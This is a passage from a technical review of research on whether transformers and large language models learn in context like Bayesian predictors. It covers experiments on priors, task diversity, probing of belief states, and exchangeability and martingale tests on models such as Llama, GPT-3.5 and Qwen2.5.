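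When the symbols were ordinary number tokens, the error fell from 0.12 bits for a transformer with 2.8 million weights to 0.005 bits for one with 152 million. The researchers then gave the numbers new labels in every sequence, with a key at the start of the prompt. The error stayed near 1.2 bits, even with 316 million weights. A network trained only to read the key did so perfectly. A separate network trained to read the key and then add got 18.6% of answers right, where guessing would give about 6%. Relabelling did no harm if the labels stayed the same across sequences, or if the rule needed no arithmetic.

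A shortage of memory or evidence cannot explain that failure, because the prompt is short and contains all the necessary information. Of Dearnaley's three possibilities, the failure is closest to (a), since the network never learned to use the evidence that distinguishes the two types of rule. Relabelling does not always cause failure. The eight-layer networks, with about 26 million weights, found a hidden code without a key. This may be because their task required comparing frequencies rather than doing arithmetic on the relabelled symbols.

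### The whole posterior

All these networks predict the next token. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to output samples from the posterior itself, such as plausible sets of coefficients for a regression. The networks had about 43 million weights. Each trained on artificial datasets paired with the hidden values that had generated them, then received a new dataset as context.

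The reference samples came from an exact formula where one existed, and otherwise from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. The score measures how well a classifier could tell the network's samples from the reference samples, where 0.5 means it could only guess and 1 means it could separate them perfectly. The table gives average scores on artificial data and the best score among several variational methods, which are faster approximations.

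| Statistical model | Transformer | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Regression models | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | 0.83 | 0.99 |

On real datasets the transformers scored between 0.65 and 0.88, still ahead of the variational methods on this measure. Accuracy declined as the data differed more from the training distribution. Results were significantly worse when an equally large feed-forward network replaced the transformer that read the dataset. The transformers lost their advantage on regressions with 20 or 50 unknown coefficients instead of about five.

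So a transformer can compute an approximate posterior from its context and express it in full. But Reuter and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden values, which next-token training never supplies. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a network trained only to predict tokens also represents a posterior.

### Looking inside the network

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on tokens from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. An observer who knows the hidden Markov model but cannot see its current state would assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Every new token moves the point, and for this model the points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal.

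The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then looked for a linear projection of the final activations onto a plane to match the observer's probabilities. The projected activations closely resembled the predicted fractal, even though the network had been trained only on tokens and never given the hidden states or probabilities over them.

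An exact observer updates these probabilities one token at a time, while attention processes many tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in single-layer networks makes a partial version of the Bayesian update in parallel, and that later layers in deeper networks refine it.

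Agarwal and colleagues also examined their networks' internal activations. In the Mamba trained on hidden Markov models, the final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A linear function of those activations accounted for 40% of the variation in the exact posterior's entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM that failed the task. In the transformer trained on the matching task, activations lay along a smooth curve ordered by entropy. But entropy in that task depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so the curve could instead be a record of position in the sequence.

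A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so removing a part and measuring the damage gives better evidence of what the network relies on. In the matching transformer, removing one attention head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other. A hidden Markov transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 1.79 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, where the full network's error was 0.029. Two networks can therefore both stay close to the exact answer at the training length while computing it in ways that generalise very differently.

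These probes mostly concern the current state of a source whose rules the network already has, from training or from the start of the prompt. In-context learning also involves working out the rules. Feder and Urbanke did not probe their networks, so nobody knows whether the eight-layer ones represent probabilities over hidden codes or use statistics that lead to similar forecasts.

### From one known source to a language model

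Agarwal and colleagues describe the wind tunnels as a lower bound, because if a network cannot follow Bayes' rule on a clean problem, there is little reason to think it performs genuine inference on text. Success is weaker evidence about language models, since it shows only that a transformer can represent Bayesian prediction and that gradient descent can find it when the training data contain little else.

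The training conditions favored the networks. The eight-layer networks needed about 26 billion tokens, or roughly a thousand per weight, to learn one family of sources with 16 labels. A language model has to learn a vast number of patterns at once, and for many of them it may perform more like the two-layer networks, which learned the obvious statistics but missed the hidden structure. The researchers also drew a new source for every sequence, whereas networks trained on only a few tasks can learn a different prior.

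Feder and Urbanke use their results to make some predictions about language models. When text is unlike a model's training data, the model's wrong assumptions should keep hurting its predictions, however long the prompt is. After a change in the source, the model should adapt only as fast as a learner that assumes sources never change. But without a known prior for text, nobody can calculate how large these effects should be.

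The experiments provide little evidence about a capacity limit. The longest contexts were 1,024 tokens, and a network could look for a hidden code using only a table of 256 counts, one for each ordered pair of labels, which stays the same size however long the sequence gets. The eight-layer networks came closer to the exact Bayesian answer between 256 and 1,024 tokens, whereas a capacity limit would make them fall further from it.

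## Which prior a model learns, and when it is the wrong one

In most of the experiments on small transformers, researchers drew a new source for every training sequence, so there was one obvious prior to compare the network with. Training sequences can also come from a few sources that are reused many times. Suppose a program picks two coin biases at random between 0 and 1, gets 0.2 and 0.8, and trains a network on millions of sequences from those two coins. The network could then be compared with a narrow prior that covers only those two biases, which leads to the two-bias learner's forecasts, or a broad prior that covers every bias between 0 and 1, which leads to Laplace's formula. The narrow prior gives a lower loss on the training coins, but the broad one does far better on a new coin with a bias of 0.6.

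Which of the two a network learns depends heavily on task diversity, the number of different tasks it meets in training.

### Two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied which of these priors a network learns in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x of eight random numbers with an output y = w·x + noise, and had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and every training sequence used one of them.

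For both priors, the exact Bayesian predictor estimates w and multiplies it by the new input. Under the narrow prior, the estimate is a weighted average of the M training vectors:

`ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)`

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25, and pᵢ is the posterior probability of training task i. Under the broad prior, the estimate is ridge regression:

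`ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy`

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with the estimate shrunk towards zero, the mean of the Gaussian prior.

Suppose each task has a single weight, which was either −1 or 0.5 in training, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1. Under the narrow prior, over 99.9% of the posterior probability is on 0.5, so the estimated weight is about 0.5. Ridge regression gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the true weight is 1, further examples will bring the ridge estimate to 1, but the estimate under the narrow prior will stay at about 0.5.

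### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 128 million sequences each and varied M. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks closely matched the narrow predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The narrow predictor also approaches ridge regression as its list of tasks grows, but much more slowly than the networks did.

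The researchers then trained the networks on more sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. More training on the same tasks should favour the narrow prior, and it did up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With more tasks than that, additional training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though the narrow predictor would have had a lower training loss. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that threshold.

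Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best predictor for its training distribution. It can solve new tasks only because of that departure. To test whether the network might be storing the training tasks imprecisely, which would blur the narrow prior, they built a predictor whose prior replaced each training vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate task diversity, the transformer still beat this predictor.

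*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a similar split in a simplified mathematical model. The test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed an explanation for why a network would learn the broad prior when the narrow one has a lower training loss. They treated training itself as a choice between two hypotheses, the narrow predictor M and the broad predictor G. The network's forecast is a weighted average of theirs:

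`forecast = s × M + (1 − s) × G, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))`

`η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)`

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the narrow predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing each one's code together with any data it needs. The narrow predictor needs a table of every training task, so its complexity grows with task diversity.

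The quantity η is the log odds on the narrow predictor. The loss term is evidence from training, and the complexity term acts as a prior in favour of simple predictors. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the network can favour the broad predictor. As N grows, the evidence builds up and the network shifts to the narrow predictor. More tasks delay the shift, perhaps beyond the end of any practical training run.

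Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on classification, and on sequences of balls drawn from urns with different mixtures of colours. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, in each set-up, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and keeping the rest to check the formula. The predicted and actual outputs had an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns.

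The formula also predicts that the time before the shift grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The experiments broadly confirmed this, although the shift came later than predicted at the two highest task diversities, which needed runs of up to 2 million and 10 million steps.

On this account, there is no number of tasks beyond which more training favours only the broad prior. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore disputed the claim by Raventós and colleagues that a network above the threshold keeps approaching ridge regression. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but the narrow one faster. However, 512 tasks is well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found even for their smaller network, so these runs don't settle the matter.

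### Data, speed and room in the weights

An ideal Bayesian learner would also begin with the broad prior, since it has to discover the training tasks from the data. Cagnetta and Christensen calculated that in their topic model, an ideal learner that knows the number of topics but not their word probabilities would switch from the broad prior once the training tokens outnumber those probabilities. Their transformers switch on the same scale.

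But a shortage of data cannot explain the regression result. At 32,768 tasks, the training vectors contain about 262,000 numbers, and the 128 million sequences contain about 2 billion examples, or nearly 8,000 for each number. If a similar count applies to regression, an ideal learner would have switched to the narrow prior long before training ended. Something about the network or its training must have prevented the switch.

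Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two such causes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains.

| Number of chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The narrow prior, without first learning the full broad predictor |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The broad prior first, then the narrow one |
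| Above about 7,000 | The broad prior, apparently for good |

The lower threshold depends on how fast two circuits, or sets of cooperating parts, develop relative to each other inside the network. When the researchers slowed the growth of the circuit for the broad prior, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold.

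The upper threshold is extrapolated from how the time needed to memorise the chains grew with their number. It seems to reflect the network's limited capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into a forecast cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Adding layers to the part that recognises the chain made little difference.

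The networks with the narrow prior also gave rare evidence of a posterior inside a transformer. They averaged information from the whole context into one list of numbers, and a linear readout could recover each chain's probability from that list. When Gibson and colleagues swapped in the list from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

Other work also links the prior a model learns to the size of its network. In *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, Ottlik, Ri and colleagues found that transformers with restricted enough capacity moved from the best estimator for their training tasks to one that suits new tasks. They attributed this to the transformers being unable to memorise the training tasks in full. Raventós and colleagues found that making their small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening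 their larger network had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more.

This kind of capacity is the number of past tasks the weights can hold, and running out of it makes a network better at learning new tasks from its prompt. Dearnaley proposed a different kind of capacity limit.

### Bayes with another prior

Ridge regression is exact Bayesian prediction under a Gaussian prior, so "non-Bayesian" in the title of the paper by Raventós and colleagues means only that the network does not use the prior of its training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues accept this and argue that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. The two groups agree about most of what the networks do, but disagree about which prior a network must use for its predictions to count as Bayesian.

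For Dearnaley's question, the broader usage is more helpful. A network that closely matches ridge regression learns from its prompt almost as well as any learner with that prior could, so it would be odd to list it under (a), a failure to approximate Bayesian learning. The result counts against his other conjecture, that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, because an ideal learner would have learned more from the same training data. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula accounts for this inefficiency with α, which makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of training steps.

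The better prior depends on the prompt. If a document is on one of D known topics, a learner with the narrow prior needs about log D tokens to recognise the topic, and its remaining error then falls exponentially. With the broad prior, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the number of tokens. But if the topic is new, the error keeps shrinking only with the broad prior.

### Can a prior explain anything?

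Taken literally, the Bayesian hypothesis is impossible to refute, because a departure from one prior can always count as agreement with another. Multiplying a model's predictions along a sequence gives the probability it assigns to that sequence, so the model defines a distribution over all possible sequences. If that distribution is treated as the only hypothesis and given a prior probability of one, any model is Bayesian by definition.

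Restricting the hypothesis space makes the Bayesian hypothesis testable. If the space contains only coins with a fixed bias, for example, a model fails if its forecasts depend on the order of the flips. The martingale test checks a related requirement, that the current forecast must equal the expected value of the forecast after the next observation.

A prior chosen to explain one forecast also affects others. The research note *A Research Question* describes a hypothetical model trained on two sources, one that produces a given token a third of the time and one that produces it two thirds of the time. In the test sequence, the token appears half the time. If we treat the token as heads in a coin flip, each head doubles the odds on the higher bias and each tail halves them. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails often differ by about ten, so the odds favour one of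 the two wrong biases by roughly 1,000 to one. The exact Bayesian forecast is then close to 1/3 or 2/3, and its expected log loss is about 0.085 bits per flip higher than that of a forecast of 1/2.

A network might forecast 1/2 instead, since such sequences are too rare in training to determine its behaviour. A uniform prior could explain this, but then the network should also forecast about 0.9 after a long sequence with 90% heads. If its forecast never rises above 2/3, the uniform prior is wrong too.

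By this standard, the account of Wurgaft and colleagues does reasonably well, because its two priors come from the design of the experiment and it predicted results that the researchers had not used for fitting. But its formula implies that enough training should move the network all the way to the narrow predictor, and at a constant learning rate the shift often stopped partway. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes fixed this, though in one case it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. In three of the classification set-ups, the researchers also had to multiply the broad predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

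There is also a problem with calling the weighted average Bayesian, because its weights depend on training but not on the prompt. For example, after 100 flips with 60 heads, the two-bias prior leads to a forecast of 0.8 and the uniform prior to one of about 0.6, so a learner that always weights them equally would forecast about 0.7. The flips are about 8,500 times as probable under the uniform prior, so a learner that applied Bayes' rule to the choice of prior would forecast about 0.6. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences from training tasks, where this difference is likely to matter least.

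### Recovering a model's implied beliefs

Instead of proposing a prior and checking the fit, one can try to recover it from the model. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, did this for transformers trained on sequences from known priors. For a network trained on coins, the method works as follows:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 flips with 5 heads.
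2. Let it generate a long continuation, drawing each flip from its own forecast and adding it to the sequence.
3. Record the proportion of heads in the whole sequence, which is one sample of the bias.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the samples is the network's implied posterior.

Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior instead. The method relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like repeated samples from a single source drawn at random. For coin flips, the source is a coin with some bias, and the long-run proportion of heads equals that bias. For a network trained on a uniform prior, the recovered prior and posterior both closely matched the exact ones.

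Different priors can lead to the same point predictions but different posterior distributions. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two regression weights and a single observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a prior that favours weights near zero can both give an average estimate of (0.5, 0.5), and so the same point prediction for any new input. But for the input (1, −1), the likely outputs form one cluster under the Gaussian prior and two under the other. Raventós and colleagues compared point predictions, so their measure could not have distinguished these posteriors.

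The recovered posteriors also showed the shift from the narrow to the broad prior for regression, urns and Markov chains. For urns with 16-token prompts, they showed the shift even though a comparison of predictions did not.

The method also answers the objection about fitted priors. Once the empty prompt has revealed the prior, Bayes' rule determines what the posterior should be after any other prompt, leaving nothing to adjust. A network trained on eight regression tasks passed this test on prompts from those tasks. Its implied prior was close to the narrow prior, and its posterior was close to the narrow posterior. On prompts from new tasks, its posterior matched neither the narrow posterior nor the broad one.

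That could be a real departure from Bayes' rule, or the method may have failed. The method assumes that the network's own continuations are at least approximately exchangeable, which nobody has established for these networks. Attempts to check similar conditions on TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables of data, remain inconclusive because they need so many samples. Aswadi and colleagues also do not know whether the method would work on large language models.

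## Whether language models' predictions are consistent with any prior

A Bayesian learner that assumes its data come from one fixed source must meet certain requirements, whatever its prior. If a language model's predictions violate these requirements, the model is not such a learner. Researchers can check this using only the model's predictions.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Formally, a sequence is exchangeable if

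`P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x_σ(1), x_σ(2), …, x_σ(n))`

for every reordering σ and every length n. Words in a sentence do not meet this condition. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti*, point out that it can still hold for larger units, such as question-and-answer pairs, even when it fails for the tokens inside them.

The full version of de Finetti's theorem states that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when its probabilities have the form

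`P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ`

where θ is the source and π is a prior over sources. It is easy to see that this form implies exchangeability, since the order of the factors makes no difference to a product. The converse is more surprising. Someone who has never considered a coin's bias, but whose forecasts give every ordering the same probability, must forecast exactly like a Bayesian with some prior over biases. A test of exchangeability is therefore a test of whether any such prior fits.

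### The martingale property

Checking every ordering of every sequence is impossible, so researchers test simpler consequences. Suppose a model has already received some flips. If its forecasts are exchangeable, the next two flips are as likely to be heads then tails as tails then heads. Adding the probability of two heads to both sides shows that the next flip and the one after it are equally likely to be heads. The probability for the later flip is also the average of the forecasts that the model would make after seeing the next one. So, if f is the present forecast of heads,

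`f = f × (forecast after heads) + (1 − f) × (forecast after tails)`

A Bayesian's current forecast equals the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. This is called the martingale property. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the forecast probability of heads after heads, heads, tails is 0.6. Another head would raise it to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, so the average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. New data can move a Bayesian's forecast a long way, but the expected change is zero.

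A forecaster can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. One example is a rule that starts at 0.5 and moves a quarter of the way towards each new flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the current forecast is f, the expected next forecast is f × (0.75f + 0.25) + (1 − f) × 0.75f, which equals f. Yet the rule gives 0.54 after heads, heads, tails and 0.65 after tails, heads, heads, and no prior on a fixed bias could produce both forecasts.

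Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) explain in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it has the martingale property and is stationary, meaning that its probabilities are the same wherever one starts counting. The quarter-step rule is not stationary, because the probability of two heads is 0.313 for flips one and two but 0.324 for flips two and three.

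Another test is whether a model's forecasts stay the same when the past data are shuffled. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for predictions to be consistent with a prior. For a coin, these are the martingale property and forecasts that don't depend on the order of past flips. A model that forecasts 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.7, regardless of the flips, would pass the shuffling test but fail the martingale test.

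### Tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. A company gives those results to a language model and has it generate results for the other 50. The patients' order carries no information, so the generated results should not change the model's forecast on average. If they do, the model is learning from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

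They tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts stated that the data were independent and identically distributed, described the type of data and listed the observations. Each model then continued the list many times, usually 200, drawing every new value from its own forecast. Two statistics measured departures from the martingale property:

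`T₁ = average of (first half of continuation − second half)`

`T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ`

Here zᵢ is the ith generated value. T₁ detects drift, and T₂ detects whether a value is more closely related to the next one than to a later one. Both should be near zero. To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor and checked whether the language model's statistics fell inside the predictor's 95% range.

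| Experiment | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Most models passed on short continuations, but more failed on long ones |
| Gaussian | Mean of −1, 0 or 1, variance of 1 | With a mean of −1, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Diagnosis | Disease in 30% of patients without fever and 70% of those with it | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

In the main coin experiment, the models received 50 flips. They generally did well over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 generated flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after receiving 100, they drifted steadily towards the outcome labelled 1.

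Long continuations are a severe test because once a model makes an error, that error becomes part of the data it uses for later predictions. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

GPT-3.5 passed the Gaussian test, but the numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71 when the prompt gave the variance as 1. Uncertainty about the mean can only raise the variance above 1, so no prior over the mean could explain the result.

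Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrank as the models received more flips of a fair coin. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation the models generated and recorded the spread of the middle half of the estimates. For ordinary Bayesian models, this spread shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. A strong prior in favour of fair coins could explain that overconfidence, but not why GPT-3.5 was too uncertain after many flips.

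GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests), generally did worst. The larger GPT-3 was otherwise similar to GPT-3.5, so instruction tuning may have made the violations worse. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences improved its results, but it still failed some checks.

### Repeated answers from newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a martingale test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They asked each model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Because the question had only a few possible answers, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

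In their detailed example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the same model largely removed the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its earlier forecasts match its later ones.

The settled forecasts could still be inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly. Its long-run answers were right only 50% of the time without the five starting answers, but 78% of the time with them.

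Settling down is also limited evidence of Bayesian prediction. *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (2026) shows that a forecaster can violate the martingale property and still become exchangeable in the limit, provided the violations have a finite sum. But *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) notes that a sequence that becomes exchangeable in the limit can still be far from exchangeable after many observations. Stable average probabilities are even weaker evidence, since a model's individual forecasts could depend on the order of the observations while their average stays the same.

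### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that exact exchangeability is the wrong standard for a transformer. Transformers use position encodings, which tell the network where each token comes in the sequence. These let it distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but they also let a forecast depend on the order of coin flips. Chlon and colleagues therefore average a model's forecasts over many orderings of the same data and compare the average with the Bayesian answer. Their argument rests on an identity:

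`average gap of single orderings = gap of the averaged forecast + cost of ordering`

The extra log loss from ordering is never negative, because averaging varied forecasts can only reduce the expected log loss. For two heads and a tail, for example, the quarter-step rule forecasts 0.54, 0.60 or 0.65, depending on where the tail comes. These average 0.596, almost exactly the 0.6 that follows from a uniform prior. The gap relative to that prior is about 0.00004 bits for the averaged forecast and averages about 0.006 bits for single orderings, so nearly all of the single-ordering gap comes from ordering.

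Chlon and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, using coin flips and sequences of four symbols. For the coin, their Bayesian predictor used a prior that gives the next flip a probability of heads of (heads + ½) / (flips + 1). The table shows the gap in bits for the order-averaged forecast.

| Observations | Coin, 7B model | Coin, 14B model | Four symbols, 7B model | Four symbols, 14B model |
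|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

These gaps are small, but they leave out the probability that the model gave to tokens other than the permitted symbols. After four coin flips, this was about 9% for the 7B model, and counting it would add about 0.14 bits, far more than the gap in the table. By 256 flips, the extra loss was negligible. The gaps were larger on a harder task, where the 7B model had to predict one digit from another through a noisy linear relationship. Its gap there was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

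To test the role of position encodings, Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, without changing the weights or tokens. The variance between orderings fell about 21-fold, but the loss rose slightly, perhaps because the model had never trained with such numbering. In another task, where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

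They also trained small transformers on coin flips with different position encodings. The variance between orderings was zero to within rounding error without an encoding, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with one. In the position experiment, the variance for Qwen2.5-7B was about 5 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger. The tasks and networks differ, but this suggests that position encodings only make order effects possible, and that training determines how large those effects are.

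How much order affects the loss also varies between tasks and models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered the 7B model's loss by only 0.002 nats and had no clear effect on accuracy. When models answered questions from several passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

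Being Bayesian on average is a weak standard. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the quarter-step rule's forecast, averaged over orderings of the flips, is 0.6, which is very close to the Bayesian answer. But the rule depends almost entirely on the last dozen or so flips, so its forecast for a single ordering differs from the Bayesian one by about a tenth of a bit on average. The gap for single orderings matters more in practice because people normally give a language model only one ordering.

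Order sensitivity also doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. In their martingale tests, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before generating each continuation, so their statistics already averaged over those orderings. Still, the two sets of results can both be right, because a bias that barely raises log loss can produce a drift that a martingale test detects. Suppose a model's forecast is always 0.03 higher than the share of heads so far. If the true probability is one half, this bias adds less than 0.003 bits per flip to log loss. But if the model has received 100 flips with 50 heads and then generates 1,000 of its own, its average forecast rises from 0.53 to about 0.60.

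### When order is evidence

The main objection to these tests is that natural text is not exchangeable. Prices follow trends, sources change partway through a document, and people who invent coin flips tend to avoid long runs. A Bayesian whose hypothesis space included such patterns would be right to forecast differently after heads, heads, tails than after tails, heads, heads. If it expected heads to become more common over time, it would also fail the martingale test.

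A failed test therefore rules out only priors over fixed sources. The coin experiments partly avoid this objection because their prompts stated that the flips were independent and came from one coin, so a model that accepted this should have ignored the order of the flips. But the statement is only more text, and a model might have learned that documents with such an introduction often contain invented data.

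The objection is strongest against the finding about uncertainty. If the coin might change, old flips gradually become less relevant, so uncertainty should shrink more slowly. The objection is weaker against the long drift towards 1, for which the prompt gave no reason, and against GPT-3.5's low variance, which has nothing to do with order. Both results could still reflect odd expectations about text, but either way the models did not make the forecasts that the stated assumptions required, which is a serious fault for the company with the drug trial.

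Training can teach a model when to ignore the order of earlier observations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports a test on models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects, and the order of earlier sets carried no information. Shuffling those sets barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another experiment, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. The models' predictions in that experiment did depend on order.

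Researchers can also impose exchangeability. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) averaged forecasts over different orderings of the examples. They also added imagined questions and answers to the prompt, keeping only questions whose answers left the original forecast almost unchanged on average. Their uncertainty estimates behaved much like a Bayesian model's. Ye and colleagues had more success by changing which earlier tokens each token could attend to than by training on shuffled data or penalising order effects.

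A different version of the martingale test avoids the objection. A Bayesian's current probability for a fixed claim must equal the value the Bayesian expects it to have after seeing more data, even if the data are not exchangeable. For example, after heads, heads, tails, the two-bias learner gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the coin's bias is 0.8. The next toss has a 0.68 chance of heads, which would raise this probability to 0.94, and a 0.32 chance of tails, which would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average of the two is again 0.8.

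*Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to models that reason step by step or debate with a copy of themselves. It measures whether a model's initial probability for a claim predicts how that probability will change. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is reinforcing its starting view instead of responding to evidence.

It is unclear how the largest models of 2026 would do on the original coin and Gaussian tests, since the later experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen used models with at most 14 billion weights. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a model's predictions are consistent with a prior may depend on how it receives its evidence. Of the several ways of supplying evidence that the paper compared, some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned heuristic.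 The heuristic often did better on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities, and in those cases making the model more consistent would make it less accurate. This suggests that the model's probabilities were wrong to begin with.

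## How language models update when the correct posterior is known

A language model's predictions could be consistent with some prior and still be poor if that prior is bad. To measure how well pretrained models learn, researchers have given them problems whose data come from a known source, calculated the right answers, and compared the models' answers with them. An error can come from a bad prior, a bad response to the evidence, or both.

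### Coins with a known bias

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They tested open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, including instruction-tuned versions, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "heads" and "tails".

The models' priors were measured with 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", without showing any flips. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to the models without instruction tuning, which generally still gave heads a probability of 60–80%. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

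Showing flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought the forecasts significantly closer to the true bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but even with 100 they did not reach it. Larger models did no better, and in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion weights), the largest model generally did worse than the smaller ones.

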